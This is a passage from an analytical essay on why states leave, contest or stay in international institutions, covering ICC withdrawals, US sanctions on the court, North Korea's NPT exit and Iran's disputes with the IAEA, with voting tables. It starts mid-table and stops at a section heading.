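| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | Investigation | Due to leave July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | None public | Due to leave July 2027 |
| Naoero (formerly Nauru) | 2026 | None public | Due to leave 2027 |
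| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | Dispute over failure to arrest a visitor | Due to leave November 2027 |

Seven of the 12 were under examination or investigation, or had recently let a wanted leader visit without arresting him. This suggests that the burdens of membership were a motive, although other members that hosted wanted leaders, such as Jordan and Mongolia, have stayed.

Burundi is the clearest case. *State Withdrawal Notifications from the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (Ssenyonjo, 2017) describes how the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination in April 2016, after a year of political violence in which more than 430 people had reportedly died and over 230,000 had fled. A UN inquiry blamed the violence mainly on state agents. Burundi's parliament voted to leave that October, and the country's withdrawal notice gave no specific reason. Ssenyonjo infers that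 the president and other officials wanted to avoid prosecution. If so, they left too late to prevent a full investigation, which the judges authorised two days before the withdrawal took effect.

Leaving also did not end the court's jurisdiction over crimes committed while the Philippines was a member. President Rodrigo Duterte announced the country's withdrawal weeks after the prosecutor began examining killings in his "war on drugs", and his government accused others of politicising human rights. The withdrawal took effect in March 2019. The judges later authorised an investigation into killings committed before that date, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. By then he had left office and fallen out with the new government, so his arrest still depended on a change in domestic politics.

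South Africa argued that it should leave because the duty to arrest visiting heads of state conflicted with their immunity and with its own work as a peacemaker. In February 2017 the High Court ruled the notice of withdrawal unconstitutional because the executive had not consulted parliament before giving it, and the government then cancelled the notice. Domestic courts can therefore protect participation in a treaty as well as compliance with it.

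In The Gambia, a minister in Yahya Jammeh's government called the ICC an "International Caucasian Court" that persecuted people of colour. Jammeh had reason to fear any court. According to Ssenyonjo, his government had frequently committed torture and enforced disappearances, and had ignored three binding judgments of the West African regional court over its treatment of journalists. Jammeh lost an election three weeks after giving notice of withdrawal from the ICC. His successor cancelled the withdrawal in February 2017, although the ICC's record had not changed in the three months since the notice.

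### The African Union's withdrawal strategy

The African Union backed these departures. In January 2016 it urged its members to consider leaving the ICC together, and a year later it adopted a Withdrawal Strategy and praised the three governments as its "pioneer implementers". The strategy combined proposals for reforming the court with legal options for leaving, and set no deadline. It was not binding, because only states can be parties to the Rome Statute. Nigeria and Senegal openly opposed it, and within weeks two of the three governments had revoked their notices of withdrawal.

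More than a third of the African Union's members had never joined the court, so they could vote for others to leave without consequences for themselves. Their support is weak evidence of how strongly the court's members felt about bias. But an African government thinking of leaving could still infer from that support that its neighbours would not hold the decision against it.

Steinberg reports that African complaints eased somewhat after members chose two successive prosecutors whom African states generally favoured and the court broadened its work to include investigations that could reach Russians, Israelis and Americans. The grievance was probably more than a pretext for many governments, since a pretext would have had no reason to fade. But the same investigations angered powerful non-members, which dispute the court's authority over their nationals.

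### From Hungary to the Sahel

Hungary gave notice of withdrawal over a case outside Africa. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the decision in April 2025, during a visit by Netanyahu, for whom the court had issued a warrant. He called the court "politicised", and parliament approved the exit by 134 votes to 37, according to VietNamNet's *Hungary không rút khỏi ICC*. He objected that the court had acted against an ally. Péter Magyar, who replaced him after an election the following spring, had promised to keep Hungary in the court. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) records that the government cancelled its notice on 29 May 2026, four days before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

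Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced their exit on 22 September 2025. Xinhua's *Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger withdraw from ICC's Rome Statute* (2025) quotes their joint statement, in which they called the court "a global symbol of selective justice" and an instrument of imperialism. They claimed to be leaving immediately but did not send their formal notices until June 2026, so they must cooperate with the court until June 2027. They plan to create their own regional criminal court, according to Diakonia's *Withdrawal from the Rome Statute by the Confederation of Sahel States* (2025).

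Mali asked for the court's help in 2012, and the two convictions that followed were of members of jihadist groups, the enemies of Mali's army. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that none of the three notices mentions the growing condemnation of these governments' own forces for atrocities, including mass killings of civilians, committed while fighting Islamist groups. Mali's rulers could find future cases much less welcome if those cases involve the army's own conduct.

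Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had already left the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025, which also removed them from its regional court. Bias against Africa cannot explain leaving a court run by Africans. The three states may have wanted to avoid judges, but they may also have left out of anger at the community itself, which had imposed sanctions and threatened force after Niger's coup in 2023.

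Chad's motives are harder to identify. In its notice, Chad argues that African courts can now do the ICC's work, and cites the special tribunal that convicted its former president, Hissène Habré. It gave notice four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, Quell (2026) reports in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Chad's foreign minister confirmed the request but denied that Chad was acting on it, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Thêm một quốc gia tuyên bố rút khỏi Tòa án Hình sự*.

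Chad may also have worried about its own legal exposure. It denies critics' accusations that it lets arms pass through its territory to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia. The ICC is investigating crimes across the border in Darfur. Benin Web TV's *Chad announces its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court* (2026) notes that the deputy prosecutor had visited Chad a few weeks earlier. All three motives fit the timing. The notice relied on statistics from May, so a review may have been under way before the American call, though the drafters could also have looked them up in July.

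### American sanctions

In the 2000s, the United States sought exemption agreements in which members would promise not to hand over Americans to the court. Its current campaign targets the court itself. A February 2025 executive order authorised sanctions on individuals, and the administration used it against more than a dozen judges and prosecutors in response to the warrants for Israeli leaders and the Afghan investigation. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would also sanction organisations that worked with the court and press members to leave.

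On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC as an institution. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, reports that the order blocks any assets the court has in the United States and gives American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it. Rubio said the sanctions would cut off the court's resources and cripple its ability to act against Americans. The six months also give members time to bargain. According to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026), Rubio said the measures were meant to let members propose a solution, and reminded allies that they relied on American forces for their defence.

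So far the campaign has persuaded few members to leave. In September, Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026) reported that other leaders had rallied behind the court. Naoero is a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people. By late November, four members had given notice since the campaign began: Venezuela, Chad, Naoero and Tajikistan. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) counted seven of the 125 members, or 5.6%, in the process of leaving.

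Even those four cannot all be credited to American pressure. Venezuela was already under investigation and called the court "geographically biased", according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026). Judges had found in March that Tajikistan failed in its duty to arrest Putin, although Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) notes that no official statement links that finding to the withdrawal. The campaign may have helped by making departure look less isolated, or these governments might have decided to leave without it.

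Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and three other members issued a joint statement against the October sanctions. However, membership figures may understate the sanctions' effect. A member can stay in the court while pressing it to drop cases against Americans, and a bank or software supplier can stop serving the court regardless of its government's position. Either would make the court's enforcement more selective, even if no state left.

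The United States and the Sahel states both accuse the court of being political, but for different reasons. The Sahel governments say it spares the powerful, while the United States objects to the court claiming jurisdiction over Americans, because their country never joined. Investigating citizens of powerful states would answer the first complaint but tends to aggravate the second, and the United States can do the court much more damage than a Sahel state such as Chad can.

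### Do states leave because of bias?

In August 2026 the court had 33 African parties, including the four that had given notice of withdrawal. If bias against Africa drove states out, we would expect African members to leave in large numbers, since they all saw the same pattern of cases. The comparison below counts countries the court had ever investigated and countries where soldiers took power between 2020 and the end of 2025.

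| | Four leaving | 29 staying |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated by the ICC | 1 (25%) | 5 (17%) |
| Soldiers took power, 2020–2025 | 4 (100%) | 3 (10%) |

The court has publicly investigated only one of the four, Mali. It also investigated the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Uganda, and all five stayed. Kenya's parliament voted to leave in 2013, but the government never sent a notice of withdrawal. A public investigation therefore does little to distinguish the countries that decided to leave from those that stayed.

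Regime type is a much better way to distinguish the leavers from the parties that stayed. All four leavers had a military takeover in those years, including Chad, where Mahamat Déby took power at the head of a military council after his father died in 2021. Gabon, Guinea and Madagascar also had takeovers but stayed. Four of the seven parties with recent takeovers gave notice, and none of the other 26 did. Because three of the four acted jointly, this is closer to two independent decisions than to four, which is too few to support a firm estimate.

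Alliances explain decisions to leave less well. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger belong to the Alliance of Sahel States and have moved closer to Russia, whose president is under an ICC arrest warrant. Chad does not belong to the Alliance of Sahel States. The Central African Republic has relied on Russian fighters for years but remains a party to the court's treaty. Close ties to Russia may make leaving more attractive, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

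The timing also counts against bias as the main cause. For more than 13 years the court investigated only in Africa, and no member gave notice of withdrawal. The first notices came in October 2016, nine months after the Georgian investigation began, and the largest group came in 2026, when the court's work was least concentrated in Africa. Resentment can build slowly, so the delay does not rule out an effect of bias. But in The Gambia and Hungary, a new government cancelled the notice although the court had not changed, which suggests that the decision depended heavily on who was in power.

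A government gains little by leaving the court if its atrocities are in the past, because the court can still prosecute those crimes. A government that expects its forces to commit more has a better reason to leave, since crimes committed after it leaves will usually fall outside the court's jurisdiction. This may explain why governments at war are so prominent among those that leave, even when the court has not opened a case against them. Governments seldom admit this motive, so researchers have to infer it from their actions.

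Unequal enforcement can still contribute to an exit when the government's real motive lies elsewhere, because it gives the government an excuse, which is more useful the more accurate the complaint is. A government that left while admitting that it feared prosecution would embarrass its friends and alarm its own citizens. One that leaves in protest at colonial justice may win applause at home, and in 2017 the African Union praised such withdrawals. In terms of the earlier model, the complaint improves a state's outside option by reducing the cooperation it loses by leaving.

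Amnesty International (2025) urged the Sahel governments to raise their concerns in the Assembly of States Parties, where members elect the judges and the prosecutor. African states form the Assembly's largest regional group and have used that position to influence who leads the court. The three Sahel exits will shrink the group from 33 members to 30. But the Assembly cannot remove the Security Council's veto over referrals, so a dissatisfied state that stays has some influence over the prosecutor but almost none over the veto, which is the larger source of inequality.

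### What research on exits and perceptions adds

States occasionally withdraw from treaties. Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 across more than 5,000 multilateral agreements. Most of these withdrawals attracted little attention.

In their 2019 article *Hello, Goodbye*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas looked for general causes of withdrawal across 493 international organisations since 1945. They found about 200 withdrawals, or around three a year. States were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, when other states had left, and when the organisation had fewer democratic members. Nationalist governments were not the main explanation.

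The ICC's record fits the first two findings. South Africa, Burundi and The Gambia gave notice of withdrawal within 22 days of one another, and Venezuela and Chad did so within three days of each other. The Sahel governments had changed their alliances before they left. But states may leave at the same time because they face the same pressure, such as an American campaign, rather than because they are copying each other. The study covers organisations of every kind and does not measure how evenly they enforce their rules, so it can be used to identify rival explanations but not to estimate how much selective enforcement matters.

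Geoff Dancy, Yvonne Dutton and colleagues surveyed about 500 Kenyans for their 2020 article *What Determines Perceptions of Bias toward the International Criminal Court?* The court had charged Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, and his deputy William Ruto, a Kalenjin, over the violence of 2007–08. Respondents attached to the ethnic groups of the accused were more likely to consider the court biased against Africa, while those exposed to violence were less likely to.

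The respondents were all judging the same court, so its record alone cannot explain their disagreement. Group loyalty and personal experience clearly affected how they saw it. The survey suggests that leaders facing charges can turn a personal legal problem into a grievance that their supporters sincerely share. Evidence that investigations outside Africa now outnumber those inside it might do little to change those supporters' minds. However, the survey covers citizens in only one country, where the accused had just won an election together, and it does not show that the respondents were wrong about the court.

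### North Korea and the nuclear treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. In March, with that request outstanding, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

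North Korea accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of partiality and objected to American military exercises in South Korea. The charge of partiality had some basis, since the agency's request for inspections relied partly on American satellite images. But the samples, which were independent of those images, also supported the request. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else had not changed since North Korea joined, so that inequality cannot explain why it decided to leave in 1993. By then, however, inspectors had become more likely to find the missing plutonium.

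North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and two power reactors. That deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving, claiming that it had only one day of notice left. The other parties have never formally settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

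Fear of the United States also played a part. Washington had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" and was preparing to invade Iraq, and a government facing that threat might want nuclear weapons however fairly the IAEA treated it. Inspections made it harder to have those weapons while staying in the treaty. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no penalty for the withdrawal. It first imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

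## Staying in but abstaining or objecting: Iran and the nuclear treaty

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Other parties with complaints about the treaty, or about how others enforce it, have objected while remaining members. Iran has gone furthest, disputing the IAEA's findings for two decades and keeping inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. In late November 2026 it was still threatening to leave.

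### What members can do short of leaving

A member that dislikes how a treaty body is treating an accused state can vote against its decisions, abstain, block consensus or stop cooperating. The effect of each depends on how the body makes decisions.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and decides most questions by a majority of those voting for or against, so abstentions do not count. A "no" vote on Iran has never changed the outcome, but it puts a government publicly on Iran's side and may damage its relations with the resolution's sponsors. Abstaining offends both sides less, and it does not always mean disagreement. In 2026 South Africa abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about climate change, although it welcomed the International Court of Justice's opinion on the same subject. It called the abstention a "principled defence" of the existing climate framework, according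 to SAnews' *South Africa explains abstention on UN climate change resolution*.

The parties to the NPT normally meet every five years to review the treaty. They adopt their final document by consensus, so a single party can block it by objecting. The objector takes some of the blame for the failure but loses no rights under the treaty, and all parties' existing obligations stay in force.

Suspending cooperation has more serious consequences than abstaining or objecting, because it usually violates the treaty. When a government shuts out inspectors, other states also cannot tell whether it is protesting against unfair treatment or hiding nuclear material, because they would need inspections to find out.

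### Why an abstention reveals little

Suppose that voting for a resolution would harm a small state's relations with Iran by 3 units, voting against it would harm its relations with the United States by 3, and abstaining would do 1 unit of harm. If the state thinks Iran is guilty and values saying so at 1 unit, voting in favour leaves it 2 units worse off and abstaining leaves it only 1 worse off, so it abstains. If it instead thinks the Board is treating Iran unfairly and values saying so at 1 unit, it abstains for the same reason. The state will reveal its opinion by voting only if it values doing so at more than 2 units.

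In June 2022 South Africa voted for a resolution urging Iran to answer the IAEA's questions, "not as punishment or malaise but as a gentle push", according to a foreign ministry statement (DIRCO, 2022, *Agenda Item 8 (E): NPT Safeguards in Islamic Republic of Iran*). That November its ambassador told the Board that South Africa remained "gravely concerned" about Iran's lack of progress (Molekane, 2022, *Explanation of Vote*). Yet in June 2025 South Africa abstained when the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its earlier statements do not suggest that it thought Iran was blameless. It may have considered a formal finding too harsh, or badly timed, since American and Iranian negotiators were about to meet for a sixth round of talks.

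Pakistan also abstained in June 2025, although it had long supported Iran's right to a nuclear programme, as Dawn's *FO confirms Pakistan abstained; China and Russia opposed resolution* points out. Iran might have expected Pakistan to vote "no", so the abstention could mean that Pakistan was distancing itself from Iran. Pakistan abstained again in September 2026, when the Security Council voted on monitoring the sanctions against Iran. Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports that Pakistan's delegate stressed diplomacy and the IAEA's role, but this does not show whether Pakistan thought Iran had broken the rules.

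A vote in favour can be just as hard to interpret. Shortly before the Board voted on Iran in February 2006, the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that India's planned nuclear deal with the United States would fail in Congress if India did not support the resolution. India voted for it and said it had decided independently. The deal later led to the waiver that opened nuclear trade to India.

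### Iran's case before the attacks

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites, and inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden enrichment work for about 18 years. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need uranium with a few per cent of that isotope, and weapons need about 90%. In September 2005 the IAEA Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it referred the case to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

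The obvious comparison is South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, without declaring the work. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, citing the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation. Both factors are relevant to how serious a safeguards violation is, and Iran's concealment was on a much larger scale. But critics of the decision argued that failing to declare such work is non-compliance whatever the amount, and that the Board had spared an American ally the formal finding. Iran's supporters therefore have a reasonable case that enforcement was selective, although this does not show that Iran complied.

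In 2015 Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. A penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by complying, and Iran could now argue that it had been penalized despite complying. The American government replied that the deal's limits were too weak and would expire.

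The recent Board votes arose from a separate dispute over uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. The Reuters extracts of the June 2025 resolution list five earlier resolutions since June 2020, all pressing Iran to cooperate.

### How the Board voted

The rows do not all add up to 35, because members that are absent or behind on their dues do not vote.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
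|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found non-compliance |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Referred Iran to the Security Council |
| June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | Urged Iran to cooperate over the traces |
| November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Demanded specific steps to explain them |
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Repeated the demand |
| November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Asked the IAEA for a comprehensive report |
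| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information on enriched uranium |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Told Iran to declare its stock and admit inspectors |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Referred Iran to the Security Council |

Abstaining never protected Iran from a resolution. All ten resolutions would have passed even if every abstainer had voted against, the closest by 19 votes to 15. Since 2022, Russia and China have voted against every resolution. Only Burkina Faso and later Niger have joined them, and both governments have moved closer to Russia.

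The totals can mislead because the Board's membership changes each September, after the agency's annual conference, but comparing only the states present at both votes avoids this problem. Of the 12 states that abstained in September 2005, seven were still on the Board the following February. Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen then voted to refer Iran, while Algeria and South Africa abstained again. Iran had resumed enrichment work between the votes, which probably reduced its support. Brazil's foreign ministry presented the referral as a chance for Iran to show that its programme was peaceful, according to Agência Brasil's *Iran and nuclear safeguards* (2006). Egypt voted in favour after the sponsors added a reference, aimed at Israel, to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

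By June 2025 Iran had regained some support. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists how each member voted. Of the 21 states that voted on both this resolution and the one in February 2006, 18 supported the first but only 12 supported the second. Brazil, Egypt, Ghana and India moved to abstention, and China and Russia moved to opposition. No state moved the other way. The comparison is rough because the two resolutions did different things, but it shows that support for action against Iran had weakened before the bombing began.

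### Support after the attacks

On 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran non-compliant, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States joined on 22 June. The sites were under IAEA safeguards, and neither the agency nor the Security Council had authorised force. Israel and the United States began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

Action against Iran received 19 votes on the Board in November 2025, the same number as before the attacks. If governments punish unfair enforcement by withdrawing their support, that number should have fallen, though the rotation of members between the two votes could hide shifts in both directions. The later votes are easier to compare because the same 35 states sat on the Board in November 2025, in June 2026 and on 9 September 2026, before that month's rotation. Support among them rose from 19 to 21 and then to 23, while the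 same three states voted against each time. On balance, four members moved from abstaining to voting in favour during a second war against Iran, even as the resolutions became tougher.

The most likely reason is that Iran's conduct had become more alarming. The earlier resolutions concerned traces of old activity. By 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Iran had not accounted for its stock of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The IAEA put that stock at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran also struck American targets in Jordan in the week of the referral, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Such attacks may have reduced sympathy for Iran in the region.

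Voting to refer Iran also had less serious consequences in 2026 than in 2006. The 2006 referral led to sanctions, but by 2026 everyone knew that Russia and China could veto new ones. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A government could vote for it to please the United States without doing Iran much harm. Press reports of the closed-door votes in 2026 named the opponents but not the abstainers, so it is hard to test these explanations on the states that changed position.

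The attacks may still have caused a milder backlash. Without them, support might have risen above 23 votes, because Iran had kept inspectors from its most sensitive sites for more than a year. But the attacks cannot explain the largest fall in support, from 30 votes in June 2022 to 20 in June 2024, because they happened later. Iran's mission called the June 2026 result a "shaky vote", according to Dawn's *Iran vows to protect 'inalienable rights' of pursuing nuclear activities* (2026). The ten abstentions gave that description some basis, but there had been 12 the previous November.

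### Iran's grievances and the uranium traces

Iran makes several complaints, some stronger than others. One is that the NPT places unequal obligations on the five nuclear-weapon states and its other parties, but Iran accepted this when it ratified the treaty in 1970. Iran's delegate made a stronger version of the complaint at the 2026 review conference, when he called the nuclear powers' failure to disarm a violation of their own obligations. The treaty requires them to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but gives no body the task of checking that they do, whereas inspectors and a Board enforce the duties of states without nuclear weapons. This difference is also part of the treaty's design, but it supports the charge that the system enforces only one side's obligations.

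Another complaint concerns Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons. Like India, Israel never joined the NPT, so it has no duties under the treaty to violate. But Arab states and Iran can point to a 1995 resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which still does not exist. The parties made that promise as part of the bargain that extended the treaty indefinitely.

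The use of force is Iran's strongest grievance. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board can respond to non-compliance by reporting it to the Security Council or cutting off assistance. The General Conference, in which all members vote, can suspend a persistent violator's rights if the Board recommends it. The statute does not entitle members to attack the violator. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. It could not condemn the 2025 attacks on Iran over an American veto. Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026) reports Iran's charge that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, applies a double standard to such attacks. Grossi said in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers,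 and he has no power to punish them.

Iran also argues that the Board's decisions served as a pretext for war. In a diplomatic note before the referral, it pointed out that the attacks of June 2025 began within hours of the Board's vote, Mint reports. The war of 2026 began a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The timing does not establish a cause. For example, President Donald Trump's 60-day deadline for a nuclear agreement had also just expired when Israel attacked in June 2025. But a government that expects a Board vote to be used to justify an attack has a reason to abstain even if it believes the inspectors.

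None of these grievances resolves the IAEA's original questions. Its investigation began with information that Israel supplied in 2018, but the agency's own inspectors found the uranium particles. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* reports that, as of June 2024, Iran had still given no credible explanation for the particles at two sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, where the suspected activity took place before 2003. The agency did not know where the material or contaminated equipment had gone. Iran had also barred several experienced inspectors and refused to supply early design information about new nuclear facilities.

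Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied on 12 June 2025 that the agency had no evidence of diversion to weapons (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*, 2025). That is a fair point about what the IAEA had proved, but a party can violate its safeguards agreement by failing to declare or explain material, even if nobody shows that it was building a bomb. In September 2026 an Iranian spokesman claimed that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). But the Board made its finding of non-compliance the day before the first bombs fell, so the attacks can help explain only the later dispute over access.

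### Inspections since June 2025

Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025, citing the agency's failure to condemn the strikes and concerns about safety. That September, the two sides agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran formally cancelled the agreement when the Board passed its resolution in November. Iran had responded similarly to the November 2022 resolution by starting to enrich uranium to 60% at Fordow, a plant under a mountain. A resolution without a penalty may therefore do harm if the target uses it as a reason to cooperate less. However, Iran could also have been waiting for an excuse to take steps it had already planned.

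Najafi says Iran has not suspended its obligations, and that attacks and threats make safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The law of treaties recognises impossibility as a ground for suspending performance only if something indispensable for carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. That might excuse Iran from giving inspectors access to a room that has been destroyed, but not obviously from reporting what happened to its uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments, citing Grossi, say there is no technical obstacle to inspecting the sites. Iran's president said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is also using access as a bargaining chip.

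A better reason for Iran to withhold information is that its enemies might use it to choose targets. Trump said on 4 September 2026 that the United States might soon strike Pickaxe, a fortified site near the enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran cited such threats in recent letters to the IAEA and raised concerns about the agency's confidentiality. Other states would struggle to tell this fear from a wish to hide the material, because both lead Iran to say nothing.

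IAEA inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power reactor from 12 to 15 September 2026 but no other site that quarter. They have never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the first strikes began. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency accepted in its 13 November report that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" but said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

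The Board met again the following week. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards the inspectors' return, as quoted in JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

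### Three failed review conferences

The same dispute had already contributed to the failure of the NPT's review conference in May 2026, where the consensus rule gave Iran much more influence than it had at the Board. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which would have put pressure on Israel. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

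Delegates in 2026 worked through five drafts, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. Earlier drafts discussed at length Iran's undeclared material and the attacks on its facilities. The last replaced this with a single paragraph that included the statement "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

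Iran had accepted almost the same words in the 2015 nuclear deal, so the promise itself was probably not the main difficulty. In 2015, however, Iran received sanctions relief in return. The 2026 draft would have singled Iran out without mentioning what two nuclear-armed states, one of them a party to the treaty, had done to it.

The final draft dropped a paragraph on North Korea, apparently after Russian objections, and another on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant. It therefore named Iran, which denies wanting a nuclear weapon and is not known to have one, but not North Korea, which has tested several. North Korea's disputed membership is a weak excuse, since earlier review conferences had named the country. The difference fits the definition of selective treatment better than most of Iran's other complaints do, though a line in a conference document is a very mild form of enforcement.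 South Korea's delegate regretted that the text could not convey "even a simple message" about North Korea, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). By November North Korea was expanding its enrichment site at Yongbyon, Grossi told the Board.

The states with the oldest complaint about unequal obligations did not cause the conference to fail. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said afterwards that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and that it had expected more from the nuclear powers. In all three failures, the disputed text criticised or put pressure on a particular state, and the objector was that state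 or its ally. Blocking consensus has mostly served governments trying to protect themselves or their allies, and only partly those protesting against double standards.

### Iran's threat to leave

The referral of September 2026 revived a threat that Iranian politicians had made many times. Of parliament's 290 lawmakers, 130 called for withdrawal "in the shortest possible time". They complained of "structural discrimination", according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, and gave four main reasons for leaving: international bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear sites, enemies had attacked the sites and killed Iranian scientists, Iran had not received the treaty's benefits, and others had used inspections for spying and political pressure. Three of the four concern security or lost benefits more than unequal enforcement between members.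 In terms of the earlier model, the lawmakers were arguing that membership was worth less than the outside option.

Lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board by 20 September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Nine days later, a deputy speaker said parliament would consider it, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, has since called withdrawal a necessity. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that on 23 November the head of parliament's national security commission said parliament would pass the bill urgently once the state's leadership decided to leave, which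 it had not yet done. The treaty requires a withdrawing country to give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests.

Iran has several reasons to keep threatening to withdraw without doing so. While it remains a party, it can claim a right to peaceful nuclear technology and present itself as a member in good standing whose inspected facilities came under attack. Giving notice would weaken both claims and might prompt new strikes during the three months before withdrawal took effect. Iran also already has much of what withdrawal would offer, because inspectors are not entering its sensitive sites. If it left, Iran could even lose the support of Russia, which supplies the fuel for Bushehr and has used its veto on Iran's behalf. The Kremlin does not want Iran to leave the treaty, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие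 сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

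## Complying when others go unpunished

A party that sees another escape punishment may start violating the treaty too, without leaving it or objecting in public. Governments often warn that violations spread this way. In experiments, people cooperate less when only some offenders face punishment. The European Union's deficit rules and the ICC's arrest warrants provide much weaker evidence of such imitation, partly because the governments involved had other reasons for their violations.

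### How one violation can lead to another

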